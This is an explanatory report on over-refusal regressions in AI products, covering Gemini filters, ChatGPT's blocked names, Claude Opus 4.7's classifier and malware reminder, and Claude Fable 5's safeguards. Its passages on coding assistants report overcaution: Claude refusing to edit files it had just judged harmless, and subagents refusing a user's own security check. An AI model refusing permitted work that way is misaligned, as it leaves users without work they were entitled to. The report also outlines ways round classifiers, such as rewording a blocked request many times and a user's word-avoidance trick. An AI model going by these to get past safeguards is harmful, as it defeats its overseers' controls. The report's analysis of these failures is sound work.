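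Losing the whole reply is a different problem from getting more blocks. If the number of blocks stays the same but each one erases a whole scene, writers lose much more work even though over-refusal hasn't risen. The evidence that blocks now erase whole replies is fairly good, because several users described the same behaviour in detail. It also matches Google's documentation for its cloud platform, where Google explains that a filter clears the content of any reply it blocks. Perhaps Google brought AI Studio into line with that rule, though it didn't say so.

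The evidence that blocks increased is weaker. One user's example of the old behaviour, a fantasy battle that stopped in the middle of a word, shows that blocks were already happening before March. Nobody in the thread had counts of blocks from before and after the change to compare.

Some of the blocked examples look like false positives. One user reported that Gemini wrote a reply about a child eating ice cream in a café with his mother, which then vanished. Another lost a scene in which a drunk superhero frees an enslaved boy, described elsewhere as 18, and hugs him. The user insisted that nothing sexual was happening but admitted to walking a fine line. Both examples involve a young person, so the fixed child-safety filter may have been responsible. That would explain why changing the settings made no difference, but it's a guess from two examples.

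Someone who appears to be Google staff replied that they had not seen the change and that AI Studio seemed to be working as intended. They described the site as a place for developers to test models rather than a creative writing platform, and asked for a recording. Users sent examples. Later in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, what seems to be another staff reply said that the team would clean up some messages that shouldn't have been showing. Users took this to mean error displays and complained that it didn't address the filters.

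According to a user, Kilpatrick also said that the filter settings shown in AI Studio dated from the first Gemini models and no longer applied in most cases. If the user's account is accurate, it confirms that the visible controls did little, but not that Google had tightened anything.

A change of model may account for some of the complaints. Google's API changelog (Google, 2026) has no entry about stricter filters that March. But it lists a model change on 9 March, a day or two before the complaints began, when Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some writers in the thread had preferred the old model. Others reported blocks on every model they tried, which the switch can't explain.

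### The Gemini app in August 2026

The evidence for claims about the consumer Gemini app is even weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) attributes a sharp rise in refusals to an app update from around 26 August. According to the article, users reported that the app blocked ordinary fiction, responded to a mention of blood with a crisis helpline message, and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

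These reports may well be accurate, but they don't show that the update caused the refusals. Google's release notes, as the article quotes them, mention only "the latest advances from our models". A provider can change a filter or a model on its own servers without updating the app. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, so the app could have started using a different model at about the same time as the update.

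The article's most striking number is a fall in the app's Play Store rating from 4.66 to 3.86, which it credits to MWM, an app-tracking site. If both figures are averages of all ratings, at least 22% of the ratings behind the second figure must be new, even if every new one gave a single star:

(4.66 − 3.86) / (4.66 − 1) ≈ 0.22

That would be an extraordinary number of ratings for a popular app to receive in two weeks, so the lower figure probably covers only recent reviews. Either way, you can't tell from a rating whether a user was complaining about refusals or something else.

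The article has other problems. It cites a user's test of 26 cases, which supposedly found that the filters blocked harmless writing but let explicit images through. It dates this test to 9 August in one place and 9 September in another, but the article was published on 8 September. It also treats disappearing replies in AI Studio as part of the same tightening, though users had been reporting them since March.

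Google's release notes don't confirm that it tightened the app's filters, so that explanation for users' complaints remains unproven. Some of the complaints are specific enough to be worth testing.

### The name ChatGPT couldn't say

OpenAI confirmed a filter fault in late 2024. Over a weekend, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't answer questions about "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how it began a reply, erased it and displayed an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, caused the same error.

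At first OpenAI said only that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. Later it said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. It didn't name the tool or explain the mistake. The pattern suggests that a simple rule, separate from the model, detects a name and stops the reply.

OpenAI fixed the problem within about four days of the first widespread reports. AI Incident Database's *David Mayer* dates the incident to 30 November 2024, and MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's ChatGPT patches issue that mistakenly censors "David Mayer" name* had reported the repair by 4 December. But nobody outside OpenAI knows when the block began. Zittrain told a reporter for The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) that he had noticed the problem with his own name "a while ago". If Mayer's name had been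 blocked for months, the quick repair is better evidence of the effect of publicity than of the quality of OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI said that refusing to name David Mayer was a mistake, so this was over-refusal. It was presumably also a regression, since the model could have given the name until the tool flagged it, but nobody has published an earlier reply that includes it.

It is less clear why the other names caused errors. Turley's and Zittrain's still did after the fix, as did those of David Faber, a television journalist, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. OpenAI may have blocked Hood's and Turley's names on purpose, since Hood had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been arrested for bribery, and Turley had complained about a false accusation of sexual harassment. Zittrain, however, said he had never asked for a block. Blocking a name also affects unrelated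 people who share it.

ChatGPT could not explain the problem. When the newspaper asked after the fix why it hadn't been able to say Mayer's name, ChatGPT replied that it wasn't sure what had happened and that it could normally mention any name. A model has no special knowledge of a filter that runs outside it. According to Google's documentation, the company's filters give the model no feedback when they block a reply.

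### What a pinned snapshot protects

Developers can pin a snapshot by requesting one dated version of a model instead of an alias. This protects them when the provider retrains the model or points the alias at a new one. They can test the replacement on their own prompts and switch when they are ready.

The protection lasts only as long as the provider keeps the version running under that name. Google's log shows how much the terms can vary:

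| Model requested | First notice in the log | Date of change | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Shut it down |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | Sent requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite-preview-09-2025 | 10 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Shut it down |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Sent requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash |
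| gemini-3.7-flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Sent requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The last two rows are the most worrying because Google had released both models as generally available, its term for finished products, rather than as previews. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only eight weeks old, and Google had advertised an introductory price for it until the end of December. Google may have warned customers by email or on another page. There is no evidence yet that either redirect increased refusals, but a developer who had avoided previews because of what happened in May 2025 would still have been moved to a different model.

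Google doesn't always act so quickly. In September 2026, it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, but said it would keep the models available until further notice. Developers who had adopted the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro in the summer of 2025 could still use it more than a year later.

Pinning a dated model name also doesn't guarantee the same model across services. In May 2025, the same dated name pointed to the new model on Google's main API and the old one on Vertex, so two developers with identical settings could have had different requests refused.

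Keeping a model fixed also doesn't prevent changes to the systems around it. OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT's model the same while a separate tool removed David Mayer's name. Developers can catch some of these changes by recording the model name and reason code returned with each reply. The name shows when a request has been openly redirected to another model, and a jump in safety codes suggests a filter, but neither would have revealed the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

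Running an open model such as Gemma avoids these problems. To do so, Darcy would have had to give up Gemini 2.5 Pro for a smaller model and pay for the hardware to run it, but survivors' accounts would have stayed off Google's servers.

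## Why did coding assistants start refusing ordinary work in early 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and some users soon reported that it wouldn't make even trivial changes to their code. Most programmers who had trouble with it had switched to it themselves, so they knew when their model had changed. A new safety classifier for cybersecurity misuse blocked harmless requests. Separately, a reminder about malware led Claude to refuse to edit files it had just found to be harmless.

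Both faults affected coding assistants, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code that let a model read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Users could often tell the two faults apart because the classifier produced an error message, while the reminder led Claude to refuse in its own words.

### The cybersecurity classifier

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 while holding back a more capable model, Mythos, because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company wanted to eventually release models of this class widely and planned to learn from trying new safeguards on Opus 4.7 first, as Bathgate explains in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. The safeguards detect and block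 requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk uses in cybersecurity.

Trying a classifier on a weaker model first makes sense because, if it misses a dangerous request, the attacker gets help from Opus 4.7 rather than from Mythos. But a false positive disrupts a programmer's work just as much on either model, and blocking a weaker model prevents less harm. Opus 4.7's users therefore had harmless requests refused during a test whose main benefits would come with later models.

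Anthropic expected to block some legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals who wanted to use the model for work such as looking for vulnerabilities. If the classifier blocked a professional who hadn't joined, it was arguably enforcing a rule rather than over-refusing, but blocking someone Anthropic had already approved was clearly over-refusal. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of reporting by The Register, describes users' complaints that Claude ignored approved exemptions when they used the API.

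Users also reported blocks on requests that had little to do with hacking, such as ordinary conversations about software, computational structural biology and prompts in Russian. Anthropic very probably did not mean to block these, so only part of the regression was intended.

The classifier may also have made some software less secure. In the Hacker News discussion *Regression*, a programmer pointed out that people often criticise AI-written code for security holes, but a test for them may have to contain a mild exploit. Programmers trying to make their code safer could therefore trigger the safeguards. This programmer had gone back to Opus 4.6 and the last version of Claude Code built around it.

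Some of the strangest reports came from users of the code editor Cursor. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one user wrote that an internal software project had run for weeks on Opus 4.6 without trouble, but every action on Opus 4.7 produced an error citing Anthropic's Usage Policy. The user couldn't switch back to the old model. *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* describes the same error on every request. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), another user reported blocks on changing a setting from true to false and on writing "Hello, world!", the traditional first exercise in programming.

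Those words were harmless, but they were probably a small part of the text the classifier checked. A coding assistant usually sends the model its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and parts of the project's files along with the user's message. If something in that material looked suspicious, the classifier could block every request in the project, however harmless the latest one was. This would also explain why the "Hello, world!" user found that blocks became more frequent when they repeated the same prompt. If they stayed in one conversation, the text sent with the prompt kept growing.

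That is only a guess, because none of these reports includes the full text that Cursor sent. The "Hello, world!" report also identifies the model unclearly, as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)". But Anthropic had already acknowledged a similar problem with an earlier model.

### The Sonnet 4.5 precedent

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, came with classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for developers, described the blocked content as a narrow category but warned that git commit hashes could trigger the filters.

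Anthropic explained that the classifiers were sensitive to text that resembled an attempt to disguise a request. People sometimes encode forbidden questions to get them past a filter, and a classifier can mistake a harmless git commit hash for a coded message. Coding assistants routinely handle these hashes, which are long strings of letters and digits that each identify one saved version of a project. Base64, a common way of writing files as plain text, could cause the same problem.

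Long system prompts with complicated conditions, which coding assistants often have, could also trigger the filters. If Opus 4.7's classifier had a similar weakness, Cursor's system prompt could have contributed to the blocks. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and the two classifiers detect different dangers.

Anthropic told developers to leave out encoded text where they could and to simplify their instructions. It also suggested using the older Sonnet 4, or writing software that automatically retried blocked requests with it. In doing so, Anthropic acknowledged that the older model might answer harmless requests that Sonnet 4.5 blocked. The page gives no false-positive rate, so we don't know how large this regression was.

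Programmers can't reword a commit hash to avoid a refusal, as they might with a question. Leaving hashes out of a coding assistant's input could also prevent it from doing its job, such as finding which saved version introduced a bug.

### What the complaint counts show

The best-known figure about Opus 4.7 is the more than 30 complaints that Claude Code users filed on GitHub in April 2026, according to SC Media. They were about apparently harmless content that Anthropic's systems had flagged as breaking its rules. Complaints had been rising steeply since October 2025.

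The timing makes it hard to blame Opus 4.7 for the whole rise in complaints. Complaints started to climb about six months before its release, soon after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Opus 4.7 was available for only the second half of April, and that month's total doesn't show how many complaints came before its release on 16 April or concerned other models.

A count of complaints also can't give a refusal rate, because it depends on two other things as well:

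complaints = requests × share wrongly refused × share of those refusals that users report

The same number of complaints can come from very different rates of wrongful refusal, depending on how often people complain. Suppose people sent 100 million harmless requests in a month and filed 30 complaints. If one wrongful refusal in 100 led to a complaint, there were 3,000 wrongful refusals, or 0.003% of requests. If only one in 10,000 did, there were 300,000, or 0.3% of requests, which is a hundred times as many.

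Growth in complaints is just as ambiguous. If a product gains five times as many users and each becomes twice as likely to report a wrongful refusal, complaints rise tenfold with no change in the refusal rate. Use of coding assistants was growing quickly in this period, which could explain a good part of the rise.

Clearer error messages can also produce more complaints. According to the Claude Code release notes, on 10 April, six days before the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed the tool's refusal messages to include the API's explanation where there was one. Someone who would previously have seen an unexplained failure might now see a reference to the usage policy and quote it in a bug report. This would increase the number of reports about the policy even if the classifier blocked no more requests than before.

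Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing blocks per million requests for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Even complaints per million requests would be an improvement, since that figure would account for growth in usage.

One set of outside measurements comes from Lech Mazur, who runs several public benchmarks and tested Opus 4.7 on harmless tasks soon after its release. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in his review of the model, *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. The model refused more than half of a set of word puzzles based on the *New York Times* game Connections, in which players sort words into groups. It also refused 13% of the prompts in a short-story test. Refusals did not affect its results on a third test, which involved finding the theme that examples share.

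Mazur found that Opus 4.7 scored 90.9% on the puzzles it answered, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6. He gave no refusal rate for Opus 4.6, but it presumably refused few puzzles, given its high score. If so, the update caused many negative flips, which are much stronger evidence of a regression than the complaints.

The cause of these refusals is less certain. Mazur described them as content blocking, which suggests a classifier, and a list of unrelated words might look like a coded message, as a commit hash does. Mowshowitz suspected that the model was also unwilling to do tasks it found pointless. Anyone with the saved replies could check which explanation is right. Neither the puzzles nor the stories are ordinary programming, so the results don't show how often Opus 4.7 refused programmers.

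### OpenAI's rerouting in February

Two months earlier, OpenAI had tried a gentler response to the same risk. When its systems flagged a request to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as a possible cybersecurity danger, they could send it to the older GPT-5.2 instead of refusing it. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* warned that automated detection could mistake legitimate work for an attack. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and said it was still adjusting its classifiers.

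On 12 February 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, noticed that it was slower and seemed different from that morning. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the reply came from a version of GPT-5.2 dated December 2025, according to the post *Ask HN* (2026). The log is good evidence that this user was rerouted to another model and that this wasn't obvious in Codex.

OpenAI had apparently not finished building the notices that would tell users when it rerouted them. In a statement that a developer copied into the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company said it planned to add these notices to all versions of Codex. Users could verify their identity to regain access to the newer model. The developer objected that people who already had the model were losing it because of false alarms, and that organisations already verified for the API would face the same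 checks.

A sudden change in the middle of a day could happen without OpenAI having just altered anything. Under a rule quoted in the forum thread, OpenAI acts once suspicious activity in an API customer's traffic passes a threshold. If Codex subscribers faced a similar rule, a user could work undisturbed all morning and then cross the threshold with one more harmless request. A bug in the flagging system is another possibility.

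OpenAI's "very small portion" was an expectation, not a measurement, and the company gave no percentage. It is also unclear when any fix was made. The user with the log later added "it's back today", which could mean that either GPT-5.3-Codex or the rerouting had returned.

A user who had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex and was then sent back lost the upgrade but still got answers, though they had to search through logs to find out what had happened. The Cursor user whom Opus 4.7 blocked at every step in April got no answers at all, but knew immediately that something was wrong. Switching users to the older model with a clear notice would have been better than either.

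### The malware reminder

The second fault in Opus 4.7 came from a reminder to consider whether a file was malware, which some of Anthropic's software attached to each file Claude read. The aim was reasonable, since criminals might ask a coding assistant to improve a virus. But in some cases Claude concluded that a file was harmless and still refused to edit it.

An ambiguous instruction can make a coding assistant refuse ordinary work. In an invented example, the assistant is told, "Consider whether this file is malware. You must not improve the code." A person would probably take "the code" to mean malicious code, because otherwise there would be no reason to check. But the second sentence has no condition, so read literally, it forbids improving any code. Starting it with "If it is malware" would remove the ambiguity.

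Users' experiences fit both readings. One commenter in *Regression* told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude then stopped scanning the files. In that case the ban seems to have depended on the result of the check. The user who started the discussion was using Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the assistant on its own servers. Claude confirmed that a file wasn't malware but still took the reminder as a ban on writing any code, and quit.

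Opus 4.7 may have been especially prone to this mistake because it takes instructions literally, while earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts of them. Help Net Security advised customers to revise their prompts for that reason. Similarly, the invented pharmacy chatbot's old instruction became a problem only with a more literal model. Some users were happier with Opus 4.7 after rewriting their instructions, which fits this explanation.

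But other users had the opposite impression of Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz found that it was sometimes reluctant to follow exact instructions that it considered foolish, which should have made it more likely to ignore the reminder.

The reminder caused more refusals because Claude received it with every file, whereas a chatbot receives most of its standing instructions once, at the start of a conversation. If each reminder had an independent 1% chance of causing a refusal, a job that involved reading 50 files would stop about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A test on a single file would miss the problem 99% of the time.

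Users who relied most on subagents may have been affected most. A subagent is a second copy of the model that the main assistant starts to handle part of a job. It typically has access to its assigned task and the files it opens, but not the whole conversation with the user. The main assistant's conversation might show that the user is fixing their own company's website, while the subagent has only unfamiliar code and repeated warnings about malware.

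A similar refusal in Google's coding tool Antigravity shows that missing context can matter even without such a reminder. In *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, a user reported asking the main assistant to have a subagent check the user's own website code for bugs, unusual cases and security problems. The subagent refused, replying that its guidelines prohibited looking for vulnerabilities in "concrete targets". The main assistant had the information that made the request harmless, but may not have passed it on.

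These refusals also cost customers money. Customers usually pay for the text a model reads and writes, so they paid for Claude to check each file for malware and paid again when they restarted the job. The user of Managed Agents said Anthropic charged for every session that ended this way. Several commenters suspected that Anthropic had little reason to hurry with a fix that would reduce its income. That seems unfair as an explanation of the bug, since refusals to write code also give customers a good reason to switch to a competitor.

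One commenter suggested a better design, in which the software would run the malware check as a separate step and, if the file was harmless, return to the point before the check and carry on. This would still cost money, but Claude would never see the reminder while editing, so the reminder could not influence its work on files that had passed.

### A fix that didn't reach everyone

Anthropic seems to have fixed the reminder quickly in some places. Mowshowitz wrote soon after the launch that the fault was a bug in some deployments and had been fixed. He advised anyone who had problems in the first day or two to try again.

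Bolt, a service that builds apps with AI models, reported a similar problem in a status notice. Opus 4.7 was commenting on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign", and it sometimes paused or failed to finish a task. Bolt told users to switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet, and later reported that it had released a fix. It called the comments a formatting issue and didn't mention a reminder, but the symptoms are so similar that coincidence is unlikely.

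The fix is hard to date from Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code. They list dozens of repairs between 13 and 18 April, some as small as correcting a misplaced blank line, but none concerning the malware reminder. Anthropic may have changed the reminder on its servers, or in the program without listing the change. Either way, users couldn't tell from their version number whether they had the fix.

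In late April, the user of Managed Agents reported that the reminder was still accompanying every file and causing refusals. The title of the bug report, which the Hacker News discussion shares, calls this a regression but also says that the reminder "still" causes refusals. Anthropic might have fixed the fault and then brought it back with a later change, as "regression" suggests, or it might have fixed Claude Code and overlooked Managed Agents, which would explain "still". The second seems at least as likely, because a fix to a program on users' own computers doesn't automatically reach a separate service on Anthropic's servers.

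If the fault had come back, Anthropic could prevent a repeat only by testing whether Claude would edit a harmless file after every change to the software. If it had never been removed from Managed Agents, Anthropic instead needed a list of every product that used the reminder.

Customers had fewer options in Managed Agents, where Anthropic controlled the software around the model. Claude Code users could replace parts of its instructions or go back to an older version, and commenters suggested these and more elaborate workarounds. The user who had reported the fault replied that these didn't help with Managed Agents. They had posted on Hacker News because they believed an earlier discussion there had persuaded Anthropic to deal with the problem the first time.

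### Two more sentences in October

Anthropic had a similar problem with an instruction six months later. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic employee Addy Osmani confirmed that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 to discourage people from recreating someone else's game. He said that copying protected work broke Anthropic's rules and that original games should still be fine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026).

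Developers soon complained that Claude Code was refusing game work that clients had commissioned, and one called the change a blanket rule against games (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*). A user posted a screenshot, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, of an instruction that may explain the refusals. The instruction forbids recreating a specific existing game and makes no exception for people who have the owner's permission.

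If the screenshot is genuine, the instruction has much the same flaw as the malware reminder. Anthropic wanted to prevent copyright infringement, but the instruction bans recreating specific games, which is sometimes legal. For example, the owner of an old game may hire a studio to remake it. Refusing to help that studio would be over-refusal, because Anthropic's policy prohibits only infringement.

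The game refusals seemed to occur only when people used Opus 5.5 through Claude Code, which suggests that the prompt rather than the model's training caused them.

Other refusals from the same week are harder to explain. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, was using Claude to run checks on software he was developing. This worked until 31 October, when Claude Code began blocking it. Switching to Opus 4.8 let him continue. He suspected a new rule against reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). Anthropic had confirmed only the change about games, so a stricter cybersecurity classifier could also have been the cause.

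## Why did Claude Fable 5 block ordinary biology and coding questions?

Anthropic tested new safeguards on Opus 4.7 so that it could later release a more capable model to everyone. It released that model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, with classifiers it had deliberately set to block almost every biology question. Over the next three months, it made some safeguards stricter and others more lenient. It explained most of these changes publicly, so outsiders can follow this case unusually closely.

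### The launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user.

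Earlier Claude models had classifiers that blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted such a narrow filter, partly because its models had become good at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the way a simple virus used in gene therapy assembles its outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic hadn't trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

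Another test, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), gave six biologists 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concluded that access to the model was worth more than specialist knowledge. Six pairs are too few to establish that, and none worked without the model for comparison, but the result helps explain why Anthropic was worried.

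Harmful biology can also look just like useful biology. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

### The safety margin

A diagram in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) arranges cybersecurity requests from harmless to harmful, with a boundary beyond which the classifier blocks them. For Fable 5, Anthropic moved this boundary further into the harmless end than in any earlier launch:

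| Kind of request | Usual safety margin | Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answered | Answered |
| Probably harmless, with a small chance of harm | Some blocked | Many more blocked |
| Ambiguous, such as finding security vulnerabilities | Blocked | Blocked |
| Clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits | Blocked | Blocked |

(An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.) In the earlier threshold example, this would mean choosing a very low threshold. In biology, Anthropic moved the boundary so far that almost the whole subject was blocked.

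The margin catches more harmful requests. It also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the boundary gets answers to requests that were probably harmless.

As a result, Fable 5 failed to answer some very simple questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and being downgraded to the older model. Later that week, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. Anthropic had meanwhile said it was adjusting its biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often, which may explain the change, but with one question asked only twice, the difference could also be chance.

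### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that Anthropic counted sessions rather than requests. Even careful readers can miss the difference. Mowshowitz, for example, described the safeguards as triggering on about 5% of a user's requests.

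A session with one flagged request counts the same as a session with fifty. If most affected sessions had a single flagged request among many, the share of requests that Fable 5 failed to answer would be well below 5%. The share could be above 5% if the affected sessions were long and switched to the older model early.

How often the safeguards trigger also varies widely between users, which the average doesn't show. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 sessions are about biology, and the safeguards trigger in 27 of those and in 20 of the other 970. The overall rate would be 4.7%, which fits Anthropic's figure. But biologists would get the older model in 90% of their sessions, and everyone else in about 2%.

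Anthropic's figure includes correctly blocked requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The company published the figure on launch day, when it could have had very little data on how the general public would use the model.

Biologists had particular reason to feel misled. Anthropic advertised Fable 5's skill at drug design while rerouting biology and chemistry questions to another model, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. The drug-design results came from Mythos 5, which found strong candidates for 9 of 14 target proteins. A researcher who tried the same work on Fable 5 would have got answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

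### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a covert safeguard, which Anthropic described only in the system card. It applied to work on the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or writing software to train a model across many computers. Anthropic already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It worried that other developers would build equally risky systems without similar protections, though it said it was unsure how serious this risk was.

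When this safeguard triggered, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not be notified. According to the original passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic could weaken the answer by changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or applying a small set of additional trained weights.

Researchers were furious about the covert limits. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called them "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the model would now limit its help with the AI side of research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He may have overstated the problem, because Anthropic said the safeguard narrowly targeted work on building frontier language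 models, but nobody outside the company could check how narrow it was.

Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said requests flagged by this safeguard would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests already did. It warned that the change would produce more false positives.

Some critics cared much more about the secrecy than about the restriction. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, however frustrating they were. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) went further, welcoming the change but saying it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

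### Two small percentages

In the original system card, Anthropic estimated that the covert safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This estimate has nothing to do with biology, and it isn't a false-positive rate because it includes requests that Anthropic wanted to stop.

Noqta (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate for the same safeguard as roughly 0.05%. The system card and Fortune both give 0.03%, so the higher number is probably a mistake rather than a separate measurement. Neither number is comparable with the figure of 5% of sessions, which covers different safeguards and uses a different unit.

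Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, it would affect at least 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). They probably sent far more than average, which would make the share smaller. Still, a safeguard that affects few organisations could disrupt much of their work, as the biology block did for biologists.

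Anthropic expected more false positives, but we don't know how many. When it revised the system card on 11 June to describe the visible version, it removed the 0.03% estimate and didn't give a new one.

### Why visibility widened the net

Telling users about a block can lead to more blocks, because attackers who see the fallback also learn that a particular wording didn't work.

Suppose someone rewords a forbidden request 20 times, and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one version gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If blocks are visible, the attacker knows immediately which version worked. But when blocks are covert, all 20 versions get a plausible answer, and an attacker who needs help with the subject may not be able to tell which one Fable 5 answered properly.

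To compensate for making blocks visible, the provider has to make each attempt less likely to succeed. Cutting the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 1% reduces the attacker's overall chance from 64% to 18%. But with the invented scores from the threshold example, the provider would then block 25% of harmless requests instead of 9%.

Anthropic gave the same explanation less formally in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. It said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them sooner. Some users were already joking about how to avoid the visible filters. One claimed that Fable 5 would help with research as long as they regularly mentioned safety and never used the word "improve".

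Even so, making the safeguard visible was the better choice. Mowshowitz argues that downgrading answers visibly in ten times as many cases would do less harm than doing it covertly, because users who know that some answers are secretly weaker will start to distrust all of them. The covert design also undermined Anthropic's claim that it would produce very few false positives. Users can't report false positives they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways of finding them. After the change, users could flag mistaken fallbacks in the apps or appeal them for API requests.

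### The suspension and the new coding filter

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards.

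Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It said several weaker models could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Anthropic was assessing its own product during a dispute with the government, so its claims deserve some caution. But the comparison with other companies' models is specific enough for outsiders with access to the report to check.

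The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said this classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

The 99% figure covers one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles others or how much harmless work it interrupts. The regression is well established, but its size is unknown because Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives. It was also intended, since Anthropic announced the increase in false positives along with the change.

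If the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic says, blocking it probably prevented too little harm to justify interrupting programmers more often. Anthropic likely blocked it anyway because a small bypass can be a starting point for a more serious one, and because it had to satisfy the government before anyone could use Fable 5 again. It developed the classifier in close cooperation with officials, so the stricter filter was probably one of the conditions for restoring access.

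The model's name, claude-fable-5, stayed the same, so developers who missed the announcement might reasonably have blamed the model for the extra interruptions.

### The August biology update

Anthropic narrowed the biology block on 7 August. It began by rewriting the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow, and described the permitted uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data based on the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. (Dual-use research could serve good or harmful purposes.)

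Anthropic said the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could get more help with interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that this still made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. By then, blocked requests went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

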